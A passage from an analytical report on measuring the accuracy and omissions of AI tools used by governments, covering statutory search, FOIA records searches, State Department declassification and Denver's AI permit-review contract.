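
Afane and colleagues suggest several reasons for the omissions. States use different words for the same idea, and some put the important language in a definition or a cross-reference. A keyword search fails if the phrasing is unusual. These reasons don't imply that the lawyers were careless, and another team working the same way would probably leave similar gaps.

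### Why STARA missed 69

The 69 misses are cases where the department listed a rule and STARA found none. Of these, 24 come from two questions: whether claimants may look only for part-time work, and whether the state covers more nonprofit employers than federal law requires.

The keyword filters seem to cause much of the problem. To save computing time, the researchers divided the 40 types of question into eight batches and wrote one filter for each. A passage had to contain a general term, such as "unemployment" or "benefit", and at least one term specific to the batch. For the batch with the nonprofit question, the specific terms included "nonprofit", "charitable" and "church". The spelling "not-for-profit" doesn't match any of those, so a section that used it would reach the language model only if it contained another term on the list.

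A better language model would not recover a passage that the filter has already removed. Such a passage doesn't appear among STARA's rejected candidates, so even a reviewer who reads the whole report can't find it. An office could measure the loss by running STARA on a few states without the filter and counting the extra laws it finds.

Some of the other misses are arguable because the department's tables include rules that exist only in regulations or official interpretations, while STARA searched only statutes. For example, Utah, Oregon and Nevada allow some claimants to look for part-time work, but the rule isn't in their statutes. STARA's "no" is correct for a legislator who wants to know which statutes to amend, but wrong for a claimant.

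Expired rules cause a similar problem in the other direction. Vermont's code still contains a wage test for extended benefits that applied only from January 1988 to March 1993. Many of STARA's 44 reasoning errors involved provisions like this, and the questions didn't specify whether expired rules counted. Other provisions are clearer. Utah's code bars the state from recovering its legal costs if its own mistake caused an overpayment, but the claimant still has to repay the money, so it is wrong to read the provision as a waiver of the debt.

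A more precise question would prevent many of these disputes. It could read, "On July 1, 2026, did any statute, regulation or published interpretation in force in this state let a claimant look only for part-time work? Count medical exceptions as yes." The answer key should also record which section supports each "yes" and which searches were done to reach each "no".

### How far to trust the corrected score

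The people who measured STARA's accuracy were not independent of it. Ho is an author of the paper that introduced STARA, the paper that introduced the benchmark, and the paper that reports the 92%. This is a good reason to look closely at how Afane and colleagues made the correction, but not to dismiss the result, because they cite the sections they rely on and anyone can look them up.

Afane and colleagues rechecked only the cases in which STARA and the department disagreed. This can show that an apparent error by STARA was a correct answer, but it can't reveal errors that STARA and the department share, such as a law that both missed, as the researchers acknowledge. STARA and the department agreed in about 1,400 cases. If both were wrong in 3% of those, STARA would have 42 more errors and its accuracy would fall below 90%. The researchers could have tested for shared errors by researching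 a random 300 of the agreed answers from scratch.

The reviewers also knew which answer was the software's, because they saw only cases where STARA had answered yes and the department no. Blind double review would have removed that influence. People who correct an answer key also make mistakes. For example, the paper cites a section of Colorado's code to illustrate a medical exception to the work-search rule, but the text it prints appears to come from Connecticut's.

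The researchers did not rescore the commercial tools with the corrected key, so the 92% isn't comparable with Westlaw AI's 58% or Lexis+ AI's 64%. Rescoring would raise Westlaw AI's accuracy to about 66% at most, if it had answered yes in all 135 corrected cases. Lexis+ AI gave only 97 "yes" answers that were wrong under the original key, so it must have answered no in at least 38 of the 135 cases. At best it would gain 97 correct answers and lose 38, for an accuracy of about 68%.

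Some of the laws that only the commercial tools reported could also turn out to be real. The researchers checked apparent false flags on three questions and found that 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 were correct, as were 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 and 7 of STARA's 9. To catch up with STARA, either commercial tool would need a much higher share of its apparent false flags to be correct on the remaining questions.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

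Two imperfect lists can also give an estimate of how much is missing from both. The department found 10 states with laws on self-employment assistance, and STARA found 14. Nine states were on both lists, so together they found 15.

STARA found nine of the department's ten states, or 90%. If it also found 90% of all the states with such laws, then its 14 states imply a total of about 15.6. In general, if one search finds *a* items, the other finds *b*, and *c* are on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *c*, which here is 10 × 14 / 9. The two searches together found 15 states, so the estimate suggests that they missed one state or none.

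The method also gives a recall for each search. The department found ten of an estimated 15.6 states, a recall of about 64%, compared with 90% for STARA. The method's main advantage is that it doesn't require a perfect answer key.

The estimate depends on what each list counts. Minnesota has no program called self-employment assistance, but Afane and colleagues counted one that lets people keep their benefits during entrepreneurial training. Without Minnesota, STARA has 13 states and the estimate falls to 14.4. False finds raise the estimate, which would have been 17.8 if STARA's list had contained two states with no such law. Someone therefore has to verify both lists before calculating it.

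The larger problem is that the formula assumes the two searches miss provisions independently. Suppose a code has 200 relevant provisions, 100 in standard wording and 100 in odd wording, and each search finds 90% of the first group and 30% of the second.

| | Standard wording | Odd wording | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions that exist | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by each search | 90 | 30 | 120 |
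| Found by both | 81 | 9 | 90 |

Together the searches found 150 provisions. The formula estimates a total of 120 × 120 / 90, or 160, so the office would think it had missed ten when it had missed 50. Both searches find the easy provisions, and the resulting large overlap makes the lists look nearly complete. Provisions that neither search could ever find don't affect the estimate.

This probably applies to the unemployment laws too. STARA used keyword filters, and Afane and colleagues suspect that keyword searches explain some of the department's omissions. Surani and colleagues also concede that STARA may tend to miss the same things earlier human researchers missed. The 15.6 is therefore best read as a minimum.

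The estimate improves if the second search works differently from the first. One lawyer could search the code for the usual terms while another starts from the programs each state advertises and traces each one back to its statute. The second search could then find a program whose unusual name made the first search miss it. If the two lists overlap much less than expected, the office's usual search misses many statutes.

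### San Francisco's reporting duties

San Francisco used STARA for a task in which omissions do little harm. The city wanted to find the laws that require its departments to write reports, so that it could repeal the pointless ones. Its codes and resolutions contain nearly 16 million words. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) quotes the city attorney, David Chiu, as saying that the code is so long that the city would probably never have undertaken the project without STARA.

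STARA found 528 reporting duties, which city lawyers then reviewed with the departments that write the reports, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025). The lawyers set aside 40 that an ordinary ordinance couldn't change or that were already gone or under revision. Of the remaining 488, they proposed deleting 140, modifying 34 and keeping the other 64% unchanged. One of the 140 required a report every two years on newspaper racks that the city had already removed. In June 2025 Chiu submitted the changes to the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature.

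The department that writes a report is well placed to know whether anyone still needs it, and a department that has never heard of a supposed duty has a reason to look up the section. Review by departments should catch most false finds. It is less likely to catch a duty that STARA missed, although staff might mention a report they write every year that isn't on the list.

But if STARA missed a duty, the law stayed as it was, and some official may go on writing an unnecessary report. The dangerous mistake would be to repeal a useful requirement, and people who knew the subject reviewed every proposed repeal. San Francisco could therefore make good use of the list without knowing exactly how complete it was.

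### A tool for cutting US housing regulations

In a search for regulations to delete, an omission can instead remove a rule. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, built an AI tool to find federal regulations that no statute requires. Public Citizen's *WaPo* excerpts a Washington Post report describing a plan to analyse about 200,000 regulations and mark roughly half for removal.

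DOGE used the tool on more than a thousand sections of Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) regulations. A HUD employee told the Post that the tool had made several errors and misread statutory language, according to The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations*. A person familiar with the internal documents said they didn't make clear whether HUD had rescinded any rule on the tool's advice, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*. The Daily Beast may therefore go too far in describing the regulations as already deleted.

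Those documents, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), show that staff received a spreadsheet with one row for each section of the regulations. The tool had marked each section as required by statute or not, and staff chose whether to agree. The instructions call elimination "the default case". If staff agreed that no statute required a section, its substantive review ended there. Staff had to write three or four sentences to keep a section the tool had marked as not required, but only one to delete a section it had marked as required.

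As in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, rejecting the AI's answer took more work than accepting it, and here rejection was the decision that would protect against a wrongful deletion. A safer form would require a reason and a citation before each deletion.

The tool could also miss a relevant law, because for each section of the regulations it received only the statutes that the regulations cited as their authority. If a different statute required the rule, the tool could wrongly mark the rule as unnecessary. West Virginia's food-stamp deduction law shows how easily a search can miss such a statute.

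These two kinds of error need different checks. A lawyer can catch a misread statute by reading the cited law without seeing the tool's answer and deciding whether it requires the rule. Catching a missing statute means searching the whole US Code for provisions that require HUD to regulate the subject, the kind of search STARA does. HUD could also have first tested the tool on a few hundred sections, including many that its lawyers already knew a statute required, and counted how many of the required sections it marked for deletion.

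No answer key could settle every question put to the tool. Some of its nine criteria concern statutory authority, but others concern whether a rule's costs appear to outweigh its benefits or whether it burdens small businesses too much. Two competent lawyers could agree on what the statute means and still disagree about those costs and burdens. An agency that wants to measure such a tool's legal accuracy would have to score only the legal questions and leave out the policy ones.

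Staff at the US Department of Transportation, like those at HUD, were supposed to catch an AI's mistakes afterwards. ProPublica reports that Google's Gemini drafted a proposed rule in a demonstration there. One employee recalled that the draft seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part with legal force. Another understood that the staff's job would be to "proofread this machine product". A proofreader could correct every sentence of that draft without noticing that a part was missing. Checking the draft against a fixed list of the parts every proposed rule must contain would reveal the gap in seconds.

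### Invented references in an Australian report

Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government contained errors that were much easier to check. The report was about the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions for their benefits. It cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte later issued a corrected version and refunded part of its fee.

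Someone at Deloitte or the department could have caught the nonexistent works by looking up every reference in a library catalogue, and the false quotation by searching the judgment for the quoted words. Neither check requires legal knowledge, and software could do most of both. But these checks would not show whether Deloitte had misunderstood a real judgment or left out one it should have cited. To catch those errors, the department would have needed a lawyer who knew the field to list the leading cases before reading the report.

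## How can an agency learn what a document search missed?

A lawyer who knows a field can list its leading cases before reading a report about them, but a records officer usually can't list the emails about a paving contract before searching for them, because nobody knows in advance which ones exist. The officer needs another way to find what the search missed, and needs to know how complete the law requires the search to be.

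### What US law requires of a search

Under the Freedom of Information Act, a federal agency must show "beyond material doubt" that its search was reasonably calculated to uncover all relevant documents, according to FOIA Wiki's *Sufficiency of an Agency's Search*. An agency can meet this standard and still miss responsive records. A requester can't win simply by suggesting that other records might exist.

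The fullest account of how to design a good electronic search comes from Scheindlin (2012), a federal judge in New York, in *National Day Laborer Organizing Network v. United States Immigration & Customs Enforcement* (*NDLON v. ICE*). The requesters wanted records about Secure Communities, an immigration program that relied on FBI information, especially about whether states and cities could opt out of it.

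The agencies had mostly asked employees to search their own files. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) suggested eight search terms, including "opt-out" and "voluntary", but more than 100 employees in one office searched without telling the court which terms they used. Scheindlin ruled that an agency must record its terms, how it combined them and whether it searched the full text. These details can greatly change the results. For example, a search for two phrases joined with "and" might return 100 documents, while the same search with "or" would return 10,000.

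The requesters' expert complained that the agencies had never tested their search terms, for example by reading a sample of documents that didn't contain them. Judge Scheindlin agreed that many of the searches were imperfect, and wrote that it was "impossible" to assess most of the searches without evidence of how well the terms worked. But this was the largest records search in ICE's history, and repeating most of it would not have been worthwhile, so she told the two sides to agree on a small number of new, targeted searches. An agency that hasn't tested its terms may therefore be unable to prove that its search was adequate, though the ruling doesn't require every agency to test them.

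One office in the case, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, did satisfy the judge. The office, which had about 20 lawyers, ran 17 terms on its shared drive, searched the email of lawyers who had left, asked two long-serving colleagues what they remembered and emailed everyone else. The search of the old email used only two terms and would have been inadequate without the other steps. The same group of requesters later sued again, and this time the court found the FBI's searches reasonable and adequately described, according to the Justice Department's *Nat'l Day Laborer Org. Network v. ICE* (2017).

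A language model may not use search terms at all. In that case, by the same reasoning, the agency should record the exact instructions it gave the model, the model's version, the files it read and any cut-off score. A small change to the instructions could affect the results as much as replacing "and" with "or" in a keyword search.

### Lawyers who thought they had found 75%

Scheindlin had good reason to want evidence. The opinion cites a review of three studies in which keyword searches found only 20% to 25% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron ran the classic experiment, reported in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985). They studied two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit, who had nearly 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) in an IBM search system called STAIRS.

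The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents on each question. Two paralegals ran the searches, and the lawyers read the results and kept asking for more until they stated in writing that they were satisfied. Blair and Maron then looked for what the searches had missed. They drew random samples from parts of the collection that they expected to contain relevant documents, and gave these to the lawyers to judge without revealing that the searches had not returned them.

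On average, 79% of the documents the lawyers received were relevant, but the lawyers received only 20% of all the relevant documents. Only one of the 40 searches that Blair and Maron measured found at least 75% of the relevant documents, and the worst found under 3%. The 20% average is a maximum because they sampled only part of the collection.

The lawyers were satisfied because they saw only what the system returned, and most of it was useful. An official who reads the results of an AI search is in the same position, and can't tell from those results whether the search found 20% or 90% of the relevant documents that exist.

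The searches failed mainly because people use different words for the same thing. The lawyers wanted every document about a certain accident, but some documents called it an "event", a "difficulty" or an "unfortunate situation". People who might have been to blame tended to choose the milder words, so a search for "accident" was likely to miss some of the most important documents. The minutes of one meeting began with somebody remarking that they all knew why they were there, a remark that contains no word for the accident that a search could match.

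Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours looking for the names of a single device. The lawyers knew it as "trap correction", but it appeared in other documents as the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and, in the city where engineers had tested it, the "air truck". The researchers stopped only because they ran out of time.

Narrowing a search made it miss more relevant documents. In a collection this size, one common word could return over 10,000 documents, so the paralegals would require a second word. In Blair and Maron's example, the searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of a useful word and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it, so a search for that word finds 42% of the relevant documents on average. For the second word, the chances are 50% and 60%, so a search finds 30%. If these chances are independent, a search that requires both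 words finds only 12.6%.

Salton (1986) accepted that STAIRS was state of the art and typical of the systems then in use. His own earlier experiments had made full-text searching look promising, and he thought a better way of weighting the search terms might have improved the STAIRS results.

### Language models as document reviewers

A language model can often recognise that "unfortunate situation" refers to the accident. That should remove much of the difficulty Blair and Maron described, and some published results look much better than those of older methods. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) examines one such result, from a case study by Keeling and colleagues for the law firm Redgrave. They compared Relativity's generative AI tool, aiR, with human reviewers who used an older machine-learning tool from the same company.

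| | Recall | Precision | Documents returned for every 1,000 responsive ones that exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 87.7% | 28.6% | about 3,070 |
| Human reviewers with the older tool | 64.4% | 39.2% | about 1,640 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows part of the problem with the comparison. The generative tool found more responsive documents, but it also returned nearly twice as many documents in total.

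In the older process, reviewers read what the software had found and discarded whatever they thought was not responsive, while nobody filtered the generative tool's results this way. Reviewers who read only the returned documents cannot find the ones the software missed, and they lower recall each time they discard a responsive one by mistake. If software finds 88% of the responsive records and reviewers wrongly discard a quarter of those, the agency ends up with 66% of all responsive records.

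A single expert decided which documents counted as responsive. The person who wrote the AI's instructions may simply have been closer than the reviewers to the expert's understanding of the request. When *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* treated both methods the same way, either by giving the reviewers the final say in both or by ignoring their decisions in both, the difference between the methods nearly disappeared. An agency that compares a vendor's tool with its own staff should therefore give both the same definition of a responsive record, and compare their recall when they return similar numbers of documents.

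Results were similar in a closely related task, choosing which academic papers belong in a research review. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared two human procedures with two runs of GPT-5.4. All four kept 42% to 45% of the papers and found 82% to 83% of the 316 that the researchers had confirmed as eligible. Google's Gemini 3.1 found 84%, or about four more papers, but it kept 57% of the total, so reviewers would have had many more papers to read.

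Each method therefore missed more than 50 eligible papers. The real number is probably higher, because the researchers confirmed eligibility only for papers that the original review had passed on for a full reading, so the 316 leave out any eligible paper that the review rejected at the start. Figalová and colleagues conclude that language models should work under human supervision and not exclude papers on their own.

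Models newer than GPT-5.4 may well do better. But a model that only matches careful people still misses perhaps one relevant record in six, so someone has to read some of the records it rejected.

### Sampling the rejected pile

An agency can check a random sample of the records that the search rejected. Lawyers call this an elusion test because it measures how many responsive records eluded the search. Suppose an AI search for emails about the paving contract returns 1,600 records that staff confirm are responsive, and rejects 100,000. The office draws 1,500 of the rejected records at random, and a records officer who knows the request reads them in full and finds six that are responsive.

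The calculation is the same as for a sample of plan-review passes. Six out of 1,500 is 0.4%, which implies about 400 missed records among the 100,000. The search therefore found 1,600 of about 2,000 relevant records, a recall of about 80%.

The 95% interval for missed records is about 147 to 871, so recall could be anywhere from about 65% to 92%. The office can fairly tell a court that it probably found most of the records, but not that it found 80% of them.

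The 0.4% by itself is a poor measure of quality, and a vendor could easily make it sound better than it is. If the search had rejected a million records, the vendor could still truthfully say that "only 0.4% of rejected documents were responsive," even though the search would have missed about 4,000 responsive records and recall would be 29%. An agency should always ask for the size of the rejected pile as well as the rate.

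For the same reason, an office can learn very little about an enormous archive from a sample. The State Department's electronic archive held more than 3 billion records in 2023, according to department officials in OGIS's *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023). If an office searched all of it and found nothing responsive in a sample of 1,500 rejected records, the upper limit on the missed share would be about 0.2%, or 6 million records. The office would have to limit the test to places likely to hold responsive records, such as the contracts staff's mailboxes from the years of the project. Blair and Maron did this because, for most of their questions, fewer than 2% of the documents in the collection were relevant. As in their study, the result is a maximum for recall, because responsive records may also exist elsewhere.

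The estimate also depends on how accurately someone reads the sample. If the reader marked six records responsive but overlooked one responsive record in four, the sample contained eight, so the estimate rises to 533 missed records and recall falls to 75%. The reader can also mark records responsive by mistake. If a colleague rereads the six and decides that two are about a different contract, the estimate drops to 267 missed records and recall rises to 86%. Rereading six emails takes a few minutes, so an office should always do it.

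Overlooking responsive records is the more likely mistake, since only one record in 250 here is responsive. An office can measure how often responsive records are overlooked by planting in the sample some that the search did find.

The six emails are more useful than the percentage because they show why the search failed. If four of them call the contract "the Elm Street job", the office can give the model that name and search again. It then needs to draw a new random sample from the documents the second search rejects. Reusing the original sample would make the search look better than it is, because the office has just corrected the errors found in that sample.

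Some offices might prefer not to test for missed documents. Scheindlin cites earlier rulings that an agency must follow obvious leads, and that courts judge a search by what the agency knew when it finished rather than what it assumed at the start. An office that discovers "the Elm Street job" can therefore hardly close the request without searching for it. But an office that skips the test would have no evidence to offer if a requester challenged the search.

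### Records that were never in the pile

A sample of the rejected pile can contain only records that the software searched. In the paving example, suppose the office never collected a retired engineer's mailbox, and the software couldn't open several thousand attachments. If these held another 200 responsive records, the true total would be about 2,200 and recall would be 73%. The test would still put recall at 80%, however many rejected records the office read.

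*NDLON v. ICE* describes several such omissions. One FBI unit asked 22 current employees to search their files, but didn't search the email of seven former employees who had worked on the program. The FBI argued that the unit's shared drives would have held most of the former employees' records. Scheindlin replied that the law requires a search designed to find all the records, and that the drives would not have contained the emails.

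In another part of the FBI, the records office asked the general counsel's staff to search, received no answer and took the silence to mean there were no records. An official had sworn earlier that the general counsel's office "reported having no documents". Software can make the same mistake if it skips a mailbox it can't open and reports zero results. An office should therefore require search reports to distinguish "searched and found nothing" from "not searched".

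Software can also help staff exclude records before the main search begins. The State Department's archive uses machine learning to label some emails as "personal" or "news clippings" so staff can leave them out of a search, according to the department's *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025). This saves time, and leaving out news clippings seems fairly safe. But an email that begins with an official's holiday plans may end with a decision about a contract. If the software labels it "personal" and staff exclude it, a test that samples only the records the main search rejected can't find it. The office would need to sample the labeled emails too.

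Sometimes the software examines only part of each record. The public search tool on FOIA.gov, which directs people to documents that agencies have already posted, used to match queries with document titles but now searches the full text, according to the Justice Department's *Upgraded FOIA.gov Search Tool Delivers Improved Results* (2025). Before the change, someone looking for a subject mentioned only on page 12 would probably not have found it. An AI tool that read only the opening pages of each contract, perhaps to save money, would have a similar weakness. The rejected-pile test catches this problem as long as the human reader goes through the whole document, not just the excerpt the software processed.

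Besides opening unreadable files by hand, an office can look for missed records by comparing the number of files it collected with the number the software processed, and accounting for any difference. It can also ask people who worked on the subject where they kept their records.

An agency can ask separately about old copies, because an office may not search for files it wrongly assumes it destroyed on schedule. According to OGIS, 46.6% of US agencies reported finding responsive records that they had kept beyond the official retention period.

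An agency can also find gaps in a search by examining the records it did find. The FBI told the court that it had no reason to think the Director's office held relevant records from before mid-October 2010. The requesters answered with evidence from earlier months, including emails to senior staff in that office and the minutes of a meeting where an official said the Director was aware of the issue. An agency could do this check before anyone sues by listing the senders and recipients of each responsive email and checking whether it had searched their mailboxes. If a name keeps appearing and the agency never searched that person's files, the search is probably incomplete.

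An agency can also collect some responsive records from a separate source, such as the paving company's own correspondence, and count how many of them its search found. Like any estimate from two searches, this can overstate how complete the search was if both sources contain mainly records that are easy to find. But it can reveal that a mailbox was left out of the search, which sampling the rejected records cannot do, however large the sample.

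### The State Department's cables

The State Department has used similar checks on a large scale, though for a different task. US agencies automatically declassify permanent records after 25 years unless a review finds a reason to keep them secret. Jeffery Charlston, the head of the State Department's review program, wrote in Perspectives on History (2023) that the department has to make that decision for more than 100,000 diplomatic cables a year and expects the number to exceed 650,000 by 2030.

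The department trained a machine-learning model on its reviewers' past decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996. The model gives each cable a score from 0 to 1 rather than drafting text like a chatbot. A low score means the cable resembles ones that reviewers released, and a high score means it resembles ones they withheld. The software recommends releasing cables that score below 0.10 and withholding those that score above 0.90, and people review everything in between.

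According to OGIS's transcript, Eric Stein, the official who proposed the project, acknowledged that the software was trained as if the old human decisions were perfect, "which is of course a risk because nothing's perfect". In a trial on about 78,000 cables from 1997, the software agreed with the human reviewers about 96% of the time and reduced their work by up to 63%.

Reviewers normally release 98% to 99% of what they read, so a program that released every cable would have agreed with them more often than the software's 96%, and would have exposed every secret. The important figure for public safety is how many of the few sensitive cables the software would release. Perspectives on History comes closer to that figure, reporting that in tests on the 1997 cables, 99.29% of the software's decisions to release and 81.43% of its decisions to withhold were correct.

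The model's first live use was on 121,536 cables from 1998. After an initial run, reviewers checked some of the results, the data scientists retrained the model, and it scored the cables again. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (2024), a poster by Stehle, Gersch and colleagues on the department's staff, is the best published account of the errors.

| | Initial run | After retraining |
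|---|---|---|
| Software recommends release | 60% | 91% |
| Software recommends secrecy | 1% | 1% |
| Software unsure | 39% | 8% |
| Releases that reviewers checked | 1,587 | 2,037 |
| Reviewers agreed with release | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Withheld cables that reviewers checked | 1,427 | 405 |
| Reviewers agreed with secrecy | 86.9% | 58.1% |

The check on releases is in effect a rejected-pile test, because people read a random sample of the cables the software set aside as harmless to see whether any should have stayed secret. After retraining, the reviewers disagreed with the software on about ten of the 2,037. That rate is low, but the department accepted the software's decision on roughly 97,000 cables, about 80% of the 1998 total. At the same rate, reviewers would have withheld about 490 of those, with a plausible range of about 230 to 880.

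About 2% of the cables, or some 2,400, stayed secret in the end. If another 490 should also have stayed secret, the whole process caught about 83% of the sensitive cables, or between 73% and 91% given the uncertainty in the sample. So an agreement rate of 99.5% can still mean missing about one sensitive cable in six. This calculation may be too harsh, because it treats every disagreement as a real secret. Stein told an audience that some of the apparent errors were problems with the data, according to Federal News Network. Also, information that reviewers would withhold after 25 years is not necessarily dangerous.

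The disagreements may also have become more common, rising from about 0.1% of releases to 0.5%, as the software took on more of the work. This could be because the retrained model was processing harder cables that had previously gone to people, but a dozen disagreements across the two samples are not much evidence.

The 58.1% in the table resulted from a human mistake. The department had expected its reviewers to agree with about 85% of the software's decisions to withhold. When they agreed with far fewer, its analysts found that the reviewers had misunderstood the guidance and had apparently wanted to release cables that the rules protected. Stehle and colleagues report that reminding the reviewers of the policy solved the problem. But if the same people had checked the sample of releases under the same misunderstanding, they might have approved some cables that the software was wrong to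 release, and the 99.5% would be too high. An agency that finds such an error should repeat any other checks those reviewers did at the time.

The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that the software had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024 and that human review fell by 80%. People still check samples, read the cables with uncertain results and watch for changes over time in what the cables are about, which the department calls topic drift. For example, one model was trained on cables from 1995 and 1996, so its training data included nothing about the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of May 1998. Old subjects can also become sensitive again, so a decision that was right in 2020 may be wrong a few years later.

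Random samples do little to guard against missing a new topic, since a sample of 2,037 would contain only about two of 100 cables about an unfamiliar crisis. The department retrained the model on a new sample of 1998 cables before using it, which helps with new subjects that are common. Its staff also wanted the department's historians to provide information about each year's world events. Reviewers could then search for cables on those events and read them separately, regardless of their software scores.

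In March 2025 the State Department reported using the model on cables from 1999 and exploring its use on other kinds of record. Extending it may be difficult, because Stein had warned that a model built for uniform cables would probably "start to break down" on emails with several types of attachment. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes briefings on automation at the Central Intelligence Agency and on a research laboratory's tests of AI models for declassification, but gives no error rates for either.

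All the error rates for State's system come from the department itself. In January 2025, Bergin requested the department's internal audits and safety assessments of these tools (*Auditing and testing of artificial intelligence FOIA programs*). The department replied by letter and closed the request. Its historical advisory committee, which had received regular updates on declassification, cancelled its September and December 2025 meetings, according to PolicyRisk's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025). This left outsiders with one fewer place to ask about the results.

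As of March 2025, the department was also still testing AI for searching its central databases in response to records requests. Mistakes in these searches would be harder for outsiders to notice than a cable posted by mistake, which anyone can read. A record that the search misses stays in the archive, and the requester receives a letter that looks the same whether or not anything was missed.

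## Does checking cost less than the AI saves?

Random samples, second searches and planted errors can show an agency what its software misses, but they take staff time, which agencies mostly buy the software to save. To find out whether the software is worth buying, an agency can weigh the hours it saves against the hours staff spend checking it and the cost of any errors that get through beyond those staff would have missed without it. If the software catches things that people overlook, there could be fewer errors than before, which would count in its favor.

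### A worked example

In a hypothetical city, AI cuts the review of an application from 60 minutes to 35, but checking the AI's results adds 15 minutes. The city handles 1,000 applications a year. Ten violations that staff would have caught before now get through, and each takes an average of 20 hours to fix.

| | Hours |
|---|---|
| Saved on review (25 minutes each) | +417 |
| Spent on checking (15 minutes each) | −250 |
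| Saving before errors | +167 |
| Ten extra missed violations | −200 |
| Net result | −33 |

The city breaks even at about eight extra missed violations, or one in every 120 applications. It can measure the first two rows by timing its staff for a few weeks. If checking took 25 minutes instead of 15, the reviewers would soon complain that the tool wasn't saving them time. But if the software let through 30 extra violations instead of ten, the city would be 433 hours worse off and might never find out. The city therefore most needs to measure the extra missed violations per 1,000 applications.

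Measuring how often reviews miss violations takes many hours of expert time. Suppose an expert reviews a random sample of finished applications from scratch, at an hour each. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 120 contains a missed violation, the expert would have to review about 360 without finding any. Those 360 hours are more than twice what the city hoped to save in a year. The expert will probably find some missed violations, since staff miss things without AI too, and the city would then need a second sample of unassisted reviews for comparison. A city with 12,000 applications a year would save 2,000 hours before accounting for errors, so it could spare the time for the test. Smaller cities that use the same product could share the work, although their local codes differ.

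The 20-hour average is also risky to rely on, because a few errors could take far longer to correct. If every error took eight hours, as NREL's researchers assumed for home solar, the invented city could make about 20 extra errors before losing the year's saving. But if one error in ten were a stair that took 1,000 hours to rebuild, the average would be 107 hours, and at that rate two extra errors would use up the saving. This is another reason to count missed violations by type.

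### Denver's $4.6 million contract

In March 2026, Denver's city council approved a five-year, $4.6 million contract for CivCheck. The city receives about 1,000 permit applications a month and accepts roughly 38% without issue, according to Colorado Politics. It wants to raise that share to 80%. The mayor has promised a decision within 180 days, and refunds of up to $10,000 in some cases if the city is late.

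The planning department had 310 budgeted positions in 2025 and has 251 in 2026. Denverite reports that 19 people lost their jobs and the city eliminated 40 vacancies. At least three of the 19 were plan review specialists who did the kind of work the city hopes to automate. A spokesman for the mayor said the software would not lead to further layoffs.

Robert Peek of the permitting office told the council committee that saving even five to ten minutes per application would be "huge time savings for our staff". Across 12,000 applications a year, that comes to 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or at most about one full-time job. The contract averages $920,000 a year, so each hour saved would cost between $460 and $920.

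Fewer resubmissions would lower the cost per hour saved. If Denver reached its 80% target, about 5,000 more applications a year would get through on the first try. At half an hour of intake work each, that would save another 2,500 hours and bring the cost down to between $200 and $260 an hour. Denver may also spend less than $4.6 million. That is the most the city can spend, and it is starting with a smaller purchase, according to Julia Richman, a vice president at CivCheck's owner, Clariti, in Denver7's *Woman who faced months-long wait with Denver permitting now part of company*.

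Council member Sarah Parady voted for the contract but pointed out that the money "otherwise could go towards staff", and asked for an evaluation after a year. If a plan reviewer costs the city $130,000 a year (an invented figure), $920,000 would pay for seven, who would work about 11,000 hours in total. On staff time alone, hiring looks like the better deal, so the case for the software depends on applicants getting their permits sooner.

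Running the tool also takes staff time. The City of Seattle estimates that a pilot with real applicants would need three-quarters of a full-time product manager. A full launch would need a full-time product manager, then half to three-quarters of a post for monitoring and maintenance. At 2,000 hours a year per full-time post, monitoring and maintenance would take 1,000 to 1,500 hours a year, which is most or all of the saving at the low end of Peek's estimate. Seattle also expects to need time from code specialists and communications staff, continuous tuning by the vendor, and perhaps six months or more of programming to connect CivCheck to its permit system.

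Seattle has not agreed on a price. It notes that some cities charge applicants for part of the cost, for example after the first several uses. Paying for each check could discourage applicants from running a final one after they make corrections.

### Human review under a deadline

Peek has said repeatedly that people will catch the software's mistakes. He told the committee that staff will "still provide final review for accuracy", and he gave the same assurance in Denver7's *Denver could turn to artificial intelligence for faster building permitting*.

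Flor Alvidrez, the only council member to vote no, cited growing reports of inaccurate AI, "especially when they are also asked to interpret complex rules and regulations", according to Colorado Politics. Peek replied that the city would start small and add modules over the life of the contract.

If staff keep reviewing every plan as thoroughly as before, Alvidrez's worry is mostly about wasted time, since a wrong flag would annoy the applicant and a human would still review any plan with a violation the software missed. But the department now has a fifth fewer posts and a 180-day deadline, so reviewers may well spend less time on an application that the software has already passed.

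Denver will track the number of review cycles and the number of projects accepted on the first round, according to Route Fifty's *Denver launches AI platform to boost permitting efficiency and housing development* (2026). These measures would not show whether reviewers are missing problems, because careless reviews improve both figures, as better applications do. For example, a reviewer who overlooks a narrow stair accepts the project on the first round and saves a cycle. Denver could distinguish careless reviews from better applications by ordering blind second reviews of a random sample of first-round acceptances. At the 80% target, the city would accept about 9,600 projects on the first round each year, so a sample of 360 would be less than 4% of them.

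The starting point for comparison is also unclear. Peek told the council that 37% of applications were accepted on the first round, but told Route Fifty that roughly 30% of reviews were. The 37% covers all of 2025, including months before the new permitting office opened. Denver had already cut its average plan review from 90 days to 63, Denverite reports. Anyone who later compares results with the old figures could easily credit the software with improvements that came before it.

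### Results since the launch

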